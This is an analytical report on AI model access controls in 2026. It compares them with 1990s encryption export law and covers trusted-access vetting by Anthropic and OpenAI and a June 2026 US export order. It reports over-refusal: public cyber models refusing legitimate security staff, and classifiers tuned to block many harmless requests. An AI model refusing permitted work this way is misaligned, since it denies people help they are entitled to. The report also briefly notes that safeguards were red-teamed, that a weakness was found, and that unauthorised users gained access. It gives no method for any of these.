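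The encryption rules failed on all three counts. Officials asked only whether an export was consistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that could justify almost any refusal. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An internal appeal had to finish within "a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision.

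These safeguards applied only if publishing code counted as speech. In May 1999, two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel held that it did in Bernstein's field, cryptography. They reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government had argued that it was regulating what code does, since code can control a computer. The majority rejected this argument because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and the government could not gain the power to license speech simply because a machine could act on it.

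The majority ruled narrowly, saying that much software is not expressive and leaving open whether object code, the version that a computer runs, has any protection. National security can justify a prior restraint in rare cases where publication would cause direct and immediate harm, but the government did not claim that Snuffle was such a case.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt messages and have no interest in reading the code, and that the rules covered encryption hardware as well as software. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not challenge the whole scheme. Judge Myron Bright, who joined the majority, acknowledged that the dissent had a valid point about the code's function.

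In an order of September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* before a larger panel and withdrew the majority opinion, which was less than five months old. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although people still cite it for the idea that code is speech.

Junger's case is better authority because the opinion was never withdrawn. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. In their view, a program's function does not remove its protection, but a court should consider that function when deciding whether the government has good enough reason to regulate.

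The Sixth Circuit held that Junger's code was speech but did not decide whether the government could require a licence for it. The court discussed intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that it is pursuing an important interest, that the harm is real, "not merely conjectural", and that the rule will reduce that harm directly and materially. The judges accepted that national security could outweigh free speech. They did not apply the test to Junger's programs, because the Commerce Department had just rewritten the rules, and they sent the case back to the lower court.

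### What the controls achieved and cost

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* took effect on January 14, 2000. Anyone who published source code for free use no longer needed a licence and only had to email the bureau a copy of the code or its web address by the time of publication. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a technical review. They could start selling 30 days after submitting a complete review request, unless the bureau told them otherwise.

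Some limits based on the customer's identity remained. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was an ordinary retail one, and the restrictions on seven states that the US accused of supporting terrorism did not change. But American companies could now share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without review. The reform replaced a barrier to nearly all foreign customers with controls on a few that worried intelligence agencies most. The industry saw the change as a victory after a long struggle, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000).

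The effect of the earlier controls is hard to judge because successful eavesdropping is secret. Officials argued that controls could work because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, but *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development outside the United States was expanding to more countries. That survey counted 805 products from 35 countries, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016).

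A count of products does not show how good they were or how many people used them. A foreign army had good reason to look for strong encryption, while ordinary people mostly used whatever came with their software. The controls therefore probably affected ordinary people more than the targets officials named.

The export controls also affected Americans. The law put no limit on encryption inside the United States, but most companies did not want to make separate versions for American customers and for export. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration therefore used export controls to influence what was sold at home. The administration wanted products with key recovery, a way to retrieve the key to a scrambled message.

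The controls also depended on the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker may need. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Before 2000, exporters could already sell some mass-market products with 40-bit or 56-bit keys under licence exceptions. A company that sold only its weaker version everywhere would have left both its American and its foreign customers easier to spy on.

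The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described a conflict between the needs of signals intelligence and those of American businesses that had to protect their information. US companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. They had an interest in saying so, but some foreign buyers plausibly preferred a supplier that did not need US government permission to export.

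AI providers can face a similar choice between making two versions and restricting everyone. Anthropic restricted everyone when it switched off Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Lawsuits that end without an answer

Bernstein continued his lawsuit after the rules changed because he thought they still burdened researchers too much. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer told the court that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. For example, researchers working together at a conference would not have to send an email each time they changed an algorithm.

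Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, who had ruled for Bernstein in the 1990s, dismissed his case in July 2003 for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A plaintiff has standing only if the challenged rule has injured them or credibly threatens to. Patel wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement". In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) said he hoped the government would keep its promises and leave him alone. He had won four rulings in eight years, but none became binding precedent.

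A case can also become moot, which means the dispute ends before a court decides it. Both doctrines usefully stop judges from deciding hypothetical disputes, but they also let officials avoid a decision by withdrawing a rule, or promising not to enforce it, once somebody sues. Even though the plaintiff may get everything they wanted, the next person affected has to bring a new lawsuit.

The litigation over 3D-printed guns had a similar result. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, to take down files for printing a plastic pistol while officials decided whether posting them needed an export licence. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that this was a prior restraint. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let it publish while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech, but reasoned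 that a delay would harm Defense Distributed only temporarily, whereas nobody could recall the files once they were online.

In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued to block the settlement, and the argument shifted to whether federal officials had followed the right procedure. Those federal cases never resolved the free speech question. The dispute has since spread to state law, where a Florida publisher of gun files has gone to court over California's attempt to impose millions of dollars in penalties for material he posted on the open internet.

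Stagg, a New York law firm, wanted to share technical information it had collected from public sources, and challenged the State Department's power to require approval first. In 2020 another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, ordered its case dismissed for lack of standing.

The challenge to the June 2026 order ended even sooner, after two weeks. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit days after news that the government had lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Even if the government keeps an order in place, AI models change so quickly that a customer may no longer need the disputed one by the time a court could rule.

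### Whether access to an AI model is speech

In June 2026 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argued that people who develop or use AI keep their First Amendment rights. Its legislative counsel, John Coleman, told The National that these include the rights to share and receive information and to speak anonymously. The right to anonymity would matter to a customer who had to prove their identity before using a model. Coleman also complained that the government had not disclosed how it decided who could use the restricted models.

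This complaint about secret criteria is the closest to Bernstein's. Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government does not make these letters public. Without published standards, a company cannot know how to qualify for a licence, and a court would struggle to tell whether officials had applied their criteria fairly. But the safeguards for speech apply only if access to a model is speech, and that may depend on what the developer supplies and what the customer does with it.

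Publishing a model's weights is the closest parallel to posting Snuffle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, says that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns. However, nobody reads weights the way a programmer reads source code. In this respect they are more like object code, whose status the Ninth Circuit left open. A developer could answer that researchers publish weights so colleagues can study and modify a model, which is a form of scientific exchange. Bernstein won in 1999 partly because he gave the court extensive expert evidence of how cryptographers used code, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. A publisher of weights would need similar evidence.

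The argument that code is speech does not fit hosted access well, because the customer never receives the code or the weights. Any speech must be in the prompts and answers. Someone who asks a model to explain a tenancy law and reads the reply is receiving information in the ordinary sense. The provider might also claim to be speaking, since it trained the model to answer in a certain way, although no person wrote or approved that reply.

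In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered both claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The judge allowed the chatbot company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

Other uses of a model look much more like operating a tool. When an AI agent searches a company's network for flaws and attacks it, the text it produces is only a means of controlling computers. The same customer could use one model both to study tenancy law and to attack a network, so a court could not give one answer for everything the model does.

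Who brings the case also matters. The Ninth Circuit stressed that it was protecting Bernstein's right to speak, not foreigners' right to hear him. On that reasoning, an American provider that wants to reach foreign customers has a stronger claim than a customer in Toronto. But the provider may prefer not to sue the government that regulates it, and Anthropic stayed out of Legion's case. An American customer such as Legion could still argue that the order cut off information it wanted to receive.

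The best reply to FIRE is that the government is restricting what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. Officials worried that people could use Anthropic's models to break into computers. Nelson made the same argument about encryption, and it is stronger for AI than it was for Snuffle, because Bernstein's program could not encrypt messages as he wrote it, whereas a frontier model is ready to use. Under *Junger*, a model's function would not settle the matter, but it would help the government justify a restriction.

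The reply works best for a restriction that covers only the dangerous function. Under intermediate scrutiny, a rule also must not burden much more speech than it needs to. A rule against helping anyone write attack code could probably meet that test. A rule that bars every foreigner from a model would be much harder to defend, because it would also stop a Canadian programmer from using the model to summarize a contract. EFF adds that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls. If that is right, the government would struggle to show that restricting Anthropic's models alone would reduce the harm directly and materially. But EFF accepts that the real risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation.

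The government could also weaken its reply to the free speech objection by treating a model's answers as controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority for the order plausible. The Harvard Law Review discusses Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to make a controlled item. This would help officials explain what had crossed the border, but it would also mean they were restricting information, which is close to what FIRE says they are doing.

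Courts may be able to avoid the constitutional question. The emergency law that the President uses for economic sanctions does not allow controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers fell within this exception. But the Harvard Law Review points out that export controls rest on a separate statute without the same exception.

Anthropic's other litigation in 2026 did not resolve these issues. The company sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and FIRE (2026) and four other groups filed a brief supporting it. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The protected speech was that criticism, so the ruling did not establish a right to supply or use a model. In September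 a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on national security grounds, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports.

### Montana's right to compute

Legislators can protect access to computers without waiting for courts to decide what counts as speech. In 2025 Montana became the first jurisdiction to enact a "right to compute", according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, an essay in favour of such laws. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right on the state constitution's protection of property as well as free expression. A person who uses a computer as a tool can therefore invoke the right without showing that their use is speech.

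Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government actions that restrict people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), the interest must be of the highest order and the state must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. This test is stricter than the one in *Junger*, which requires only an important interest.

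If a Montana agency wanted to prevent cyberattacks by requiring every company to obtain a licence before using a frontier model, it could cite public safety. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists this among the interests that the Act recognises, along with preventing fraud and protecting minors from harmful synthetic content. But the agency would also have to explain why it needed to license a law firm that drafts contracts, and why a narrower rule on hacking tools would not be enough. Because the Act uses the word "lawful", legislators could still restrict a particular use by making it illegal. The Act also refers to the rights of "citizens", so it is unclear how much it would help a foreign engineer living in Montana.

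Other states have shown interest in right-to-compute laws, including Ohio, where legislators introduced a bill later in 2025. But a state law cannot override federal export controls, and Montana's is not intended to, according to BillTrack50's summary. Montana's Act would not have restored Fable 5 to a customer in Helena in June 2026. The Act also restricts only the government, so it does not apply when an AI company decides on its own to refuse a customer.

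## Vetting of users by AI companies for cyber and biology models

In 2026, AI companies decided for themselves who could use their strongest models for computer security and biology. They used trusted access schemes, which give vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

Companies adopted trusted access because attackers and defenders want the same skills from a model. If a company makes its public model refuse requests to find or exploit security flaws, the model also refuses honest security staff. Many of them were running into high refusal rates by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

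### Anthropic's invited partners

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to put Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, to defensive use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's staff had already used the model to find a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash any machine running the system.

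Glasswing was invitation-only, Fortune (2026) reported. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in June. That brought the total to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

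This criterion measures how much good a partner could do with the model, not whether the organisations left out were dangerous. A small hospital would fail it even if nobody considered the hospital a risk. By June, Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws under the programme. That is good evidence that the partners used their access, but it doesn't show how many attacks Anthropic prevented by refusing everyone else.

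Anthropic's partners at first wanted confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them. In May, Anthropic told them they could share their findings with other companies, regulators, volunteer software maintainers and the press, subject to the usual rules on responsibly disclosing flaws, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

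On October 6 Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through an expanded scheme with three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and individuals may apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that test computer systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and it allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users to test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government, and it is moving the Glasswing partners into it.

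Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more proof. An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs something like a recognised accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

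### OpenAI's larger programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, the month Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued against confining cyber capabilities to "a small number of selected organizations". The company reasoned that criminals would use whatever tools they could get, and that defence depended on thousands of utilities, banks, local governments and software suppliers. It proposed admitting many more defenders and monitoring the users of its most permissive models more closely.

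By September, thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, now called Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general models, and individual adults may apply for it. Daybreak Red is for organisations and adds models trained specially for cybersecurity. Access to the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

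An individual must have a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that Persona, an identity verification company, runs a check, and OpenAI then reviews whether the applicant is suitable.

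A user's access tier can matter more than admission to the programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models carried out advanced requests in a test, such as developing a chain of exploits. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue access therefore gave an independent researcher almost no extra help with such requests, though it does help with more routine tasks. The later GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users.

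Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices have become more similar than the positions they argued for in April. Anthropic now accepts individuals, while OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for approved organisations. Both also choose defenders partly for their usefulness. OpenAI, for example, considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours a large security vendor over a student with an equally clean record.

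### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI uses a similar scheme for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research that it announced in April 2026. The model helps scientists review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments, all of which could also help someone develop a pathogen. At launch, OpenAI limited access to qualified business customers in the United States, including Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*.

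OpenAI has since added other routes. Organisations with an OpenAI Enterprise or Business agreement may apply, and laboratories at US universities have a separate academic plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI also invites government and public-health teams to request access for research and preparedness. Its *Request access* lists "beneficial use" as a principle for choosing among applicants, meaning the organisation must do legitimate scientific research. Customers that only want to use OpenAI's general models for biology can apply to a separate tier, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

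The case for selective access is somewhat different in biology. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, so a few months' head start over attackers is valuable, but nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen that quickly. OpenAI's argument for Rosalind relies more on the value of the research itself, so wrongly refusing access can delay a drug or diagnostic test.

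### Losing access and contesting a refusal

In late 2026 the rules of the three schemes were as follows.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for the lowest tier; organisations for all three | Adults for Blue; organisations for Blue and Red | Business customers, US university laboratories, government and public-health teams |
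| Checks | Identity or business registration, security controls, and proof of expertise for Red Team Access | Identity and a security key, or a business check and a suitability review | A review of the organisation and its research |
| Monitoring | Anthropic retains data by default, and its staff can review automated warnings | OpenAI monitors accounts and still blocks some requests | Approved users only, under safety and compliance requirements |
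| Loss of access | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies | At OpenAI's sole discretion, without a refund | OpenAI hosts the model and can cut users off |
| After a refusal | The applicant may reapply after seven days | The applicant may get another attempt; support staff cannot overturn the decision | The applicant may become eligible later |

Anthropic and OpenAI host their models, so they can keep monitoring users after approving them. But Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention, and it plans to let others keep the records on systems they control. Both arrangements protect clients' secrets but make monitoring harder.

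OpenAI's contract with participating organisations puts most of the risk on the customer. OpenAI's published terms let it suspend access whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. A customer that breaks the terms must also cover any damages OpenAI has to pay to third parties as a result, and the usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply. This gives approved firms, at least those with enough money to lose, a strong reason to supervise their staff.

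Refused applicants have few ways to correct a mistake. OpenAI's support staff cannot reveal the checks behind a failed verification. In one case, the company removed some individual users from Daybreak Blue after fixing a fault in its verification process. OpenAI apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

A security researcher described a similar problem in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher had passed the identity check but still could not get access, and support staff had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. This is one applicant's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not share, but the applicant had no way to find out. By contrast, the EU's rules on chemicals that can be used to make bombs guarantee hobbyists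 an appeal.

### Promote, manage or deny by default

The theory behind these schemes is called differential access. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon trace the term to their May 2025 report and define it as a strategy to tilt cybersecurity towards defence by shaping who gets advanced AI capabilities. The "differential" is the gap between defenders and attackers, which a developer can widen by helping defenders as well as by holding attackers back.

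The theory gives developers three approaches. They can promote access to low-risk capabilities by releasing them openly and encouraging defenders to use them, giving them money or technical help if necessary. They can manage access to riskier capabilities through identity checks and controls on use. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give an ordinary criminal the abilities of state hackers, they can deny access by default and make exceptions for only a few users.

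The right approach depends on the customer as well as the model. A developer should ask whether the customer can use the model competently and protect it from theft, and how many other people depend on the customer's security. A large security firm might therefore qualify for a model that a small firm could not get. But some defenders should get access even under the strictest approach, because attackers may steal a similar model or build their own.

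Glasswing in April was close to denial by default, and Daybreak Blue is a clear case of managed access. Ee and Kraprayoon supported managed access but thought that neither company had a concrete plan to help the organisations that most needed protection. They compared restrictions on a model to a pandemic lockdown, which gives time to make and distribute a vaccine. They wrote that, on past trends, open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. Defenders who have not fixed their systems by then have gained little from the delay.

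AI has also sped up the discovery of software flaws more than their repair. Developers have to test each patch, since a bad one can break the systems it is meant to protect, and a hospital may be unable to switch off its equipment to install a patch. Giving software makers early access does not remove these delays.

### A worked example of screening

Attackers are probably rare among applicants to trusted-access schemes, which makes screening harder. Suppose a hypothetical scheme receives 100,000 applications, 100 of them malicious, and the company refuses 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and 5 per cent of the rest. It would refuse 4,995 legitimate applicants along with 90 malicious ones, and would still admit 10 malicious applicants.

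The company stops 90 attackers and admits 10. It also wrongly refuses 4,995 of the 99,900 honest applicants, or 5 per cent. About 98 per cent of the people it refuses are honest, even though its test is right for at least 90 per cent of attackers and of honest applicants.

To compare this with admitting everyone, let *H* be the average harm that a blocked attacker would have done with the model, and *C* the cost of one wrong refusal. Some blocked attackers will simply use another model, so let *s* be the share who find no good substitute. Screening prevents harm worth 90 × *s* × *H* and costs 4,995 × *C*. It pays only if

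*s* × *H* > 55.5 × *C*

If *s* is 0.2, meaning four out of five blocked attackers find a substitute, *H* must be more than 277.5 times *C*. If a wrong refusal costs $2,000, the average blocked attacker would have to be capable of more than $555,000 of harm.

The result depends heavily on the rate of wrong refusals. If the company cut that rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and changed nothing else, it would refuse 999 honest applicants. The 277.5 would fall to 55.5, and the $555,000 to $111,000. An appeal that corrected four out of five wrong refusals would have the same effect, as long as it did not also admit attackers who had been refused. A scheme without an appeal is therefore harder to justify.

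The example also shows when a company should admit nobody. After screening, 94,905 honest users and 10 attackers have the model. If access is worth $2,000 to each honest user, and *s* is again 0.2, the attackers' harm outweighs the honest users' benefit once *H* exceeds about $95 million. The company should therefore let everyone in if *H* is below $555,000, use managed access if *H* is between $555,000 and about $95 million, and keep the model to itself if *H* is higher.

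Vetting would probably work less well against real attackers than this calculation suggests. A screening test is likely to catch careless criminals, but a well-funded group can set up a genuine company, hire certified testers or steal an approved user's account. The 10 attackers who get through may therefore be more dangerous than the 90 who do not. Attackers can also avoid vetting entirely, as did the unauthorised users who gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. However, monitoring may catch some of the 10 later, and some attackers may never apply because they do not want to show identification.

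*C* could also be far higher than $2,000 if a refused researcher would have found a serious flaw in widely used software. The value of *s* depends largely on which models an attacker can download. The availability of such models matters even more for bans on Chinese-controlled customers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that vetting is not expected to prevent all misuse and works alongside other safeguards. This is reasonable, but nobody can check it without knowing how many honest and malicious applicants the company turns away.

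### A seller's freedom to refuse

A company may usually refuse a customer, even if the refusal does more harm than good. When Anthropic rejects an applicant, no one is blocking an agreed sale, because Anthropic never agreed to sell. It is using the same freedom that a customer has not to buy. The US Supreme Court recognised a manufacturer's general right to choose its customers in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919).

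A company's freedom to refuse customers is easiest to defend when those customers can go elsewhere. English and American common law long required innkeepers and carriers to serve anyone who came, on reasonable terms, partly because a traveller at night might find no other inn. If only one company sold a model that defenders needed, the effect of its refusals would start to resemble that of a government ban.

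Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, which suggests that the companies have considerable power over customers. But within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos on cybersecurity tests, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. A second seller can also limit the damage from one company's mistake, as when the researcher who failed OpenAI's check passed Anthropic's.

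American competition law would rarely help a customer who is refused access to a model. The customer would have to show that the provider had monopoly power or was trying to get it, and even monopolists may usually decline to deal. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and turn judges into central planners. In the best-known exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell tickets to that owner even at the normal price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it seemed willing to lose money to hurt a competitor.

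European law imposes stricter duties on dominant companies. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a refusal to supply a rival can be unlawful if the product is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate competition, and the refusal has no objective justification. In 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's top court relaxed the indispensability requirement for platforms built for others to use. A dominant company may now act unlawfully by shutting out an app that could survive without the platform. AI companies also build their models for others to use, so a dominant one might face a similar claim. But the court accepted that a threat to the platform's security can justify a refusal, and an AI company with good evidence of such a threat would have a strong defence.

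Anthropic and OpenAI have a conflict of interest in vetting users, since they sell security products of their own. Anthropic's product, Claude Security, began scanning customers' code with Mythos 5 in August 2026. A rival needs Anthropic's approval to sell a product built on Mythos, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) defends that rule on security grounds, arguing that someone who receives only a patch or an alert cannot steer the model towards an attack. Claude Security works under the same restriction. A company with a rival product must still explain it to Anthropic, which then decides whether it may be sold. An outside reviewer would remove much of the suspicion this creates.

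AI companies would run a greater legal risk by refusing customers jointly than by refusing them separately. OpenAI has proposed that they share information about abuse through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Warning each other about an abuse technique or a hacked account seems sensible. But if they agreed on a common blacklist, a customer listed by mistake would lose every supplier at once and could sue them for an unlawful boycott.

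Discrimination law limits the reasons for a refusal, even where a company has no market power. Section 1981, a US civil rights statute, forbids private businesses to refuse a contract because of race. California's Unruh Act also covers national origin, citizenship and immigration status. In *White v. Square* (2019), the California Supreme Court allowed a person who had read online terms that excluded him to sue under the Act without first signing up. The Act protects only people within California's jurisdiction, such as a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

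British law treats nationality as part of race, so a company that serves the British public may not, in general, reject an applicant in London for being Indian. A rule based on where the applicant lives is easier to defend, because the company can argue that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. None of these laws specifically protects small firms or people without professional certificates, and most of the defenders whom trusted access leaves out belong to groups like these.

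### Smaller defenders

Freelance testers, however skilled, cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or for Daybreak Red. A new testing firm must have been registered for a year before it can use Anthropic's route for smaller firms. These conditions are reasonable evidence of identity and competence, but established companies can meet them with little effort. Over time, the rules may help those companies win clients from newcomers that have to use weaker tools.

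Approval also does little for an organisation that cannot afford the model or has nobody to run it. Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. Ee and Kraprayoon are most concerned about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which hold sensitive data or run vital systems but have long spent too little on security. These organisations used to be fairly safe because human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but AI makes it cheaper to attack all of them.

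Both companies have responded with funding. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. It wanted them to use the access within six months, starting in the United States. These commitments answer part of the criticism that Ee and Kraprayoon made in June. They are also a way to win customers, because they largely subsidise the companies' own products.

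Small organisations may benefit more from security products that use a restricted model in the background than from direct access to the model. A hospital could receive a list of suggested fixes from its existing supplier without applying for access to Mythos or learning how to prompt it. OpenAI said in September that its partners were offering more than 35 products and services built on its cyber models. Such products give users much of the benefit without the dangerous capability, so each wrongful refusal of access should do less harm.

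### Countries outside the programmes

Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies. By early June the UK's AI Security Institute had used Mythos, and Anthropic had offered access to the EU, but most other governments and central banks had neither Mythos nor OpenAI's equivalent. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that these institutions could come to depend on American firms for their security. The June expansion reached 15 countries. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

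Excluded countries get some protection, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, users everywhere can install the patch. But many users don't install patches promptly. In 2017, a computer worm spread to more than 200,000 machines and disrupted hospitals across England, about two months after Microsoft had published a fix. Microsoft also won't examine software that it didn't make, such as a program that a Kenyan bank wrote for its own use.

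An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave some of the reasons for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment in which it operates and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. The concern is legitimate, because even an honest bank might have to comply if its own government demanded the model. But the bank cannot address it, since better security and a spotless record would not change its country's law. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, a rule based on the applicant's own business.

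Chatham House recommends that countries without their own frontier models negotiate as a group, since AI companies want their trust and business. That might get Japan or Brazil access to the models. It would help a poor country that buys little software less, even though an attack there could spread to other countries.

### Who should run the tiers

Refused customers might accept the decision more readily if someone other than the seller made it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with checks that increase with the model's capability and autonomy. They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and oversee access. They argue that companies can assign tiers quickly but nobody verifies the result, and that thresholds in legislation are authoritative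 but slow and coarse.

An independent body could publish its criteria, apply them equally to rival companies and hear appeals. It would have no products of its own to protect. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. But the body would need legal authority to forbid a sale that the seller wanted to make.

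## The June 2026 US order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, US officials used export controls to restrict access to AI models for the first time, after years of applying them to AI chips. The order barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lasted 18 days. During that time, lawyers argued about whether export law covers the use of a model that never leaves its provider's computers, and security experts argued about whether the danger justified an order. People paid less attention to whether a person's nationality helps predict the risk of letting them use a model.

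### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing.

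Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The testers included the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

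Within three days the government learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. According to a source close to the company, the officials gave no details and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

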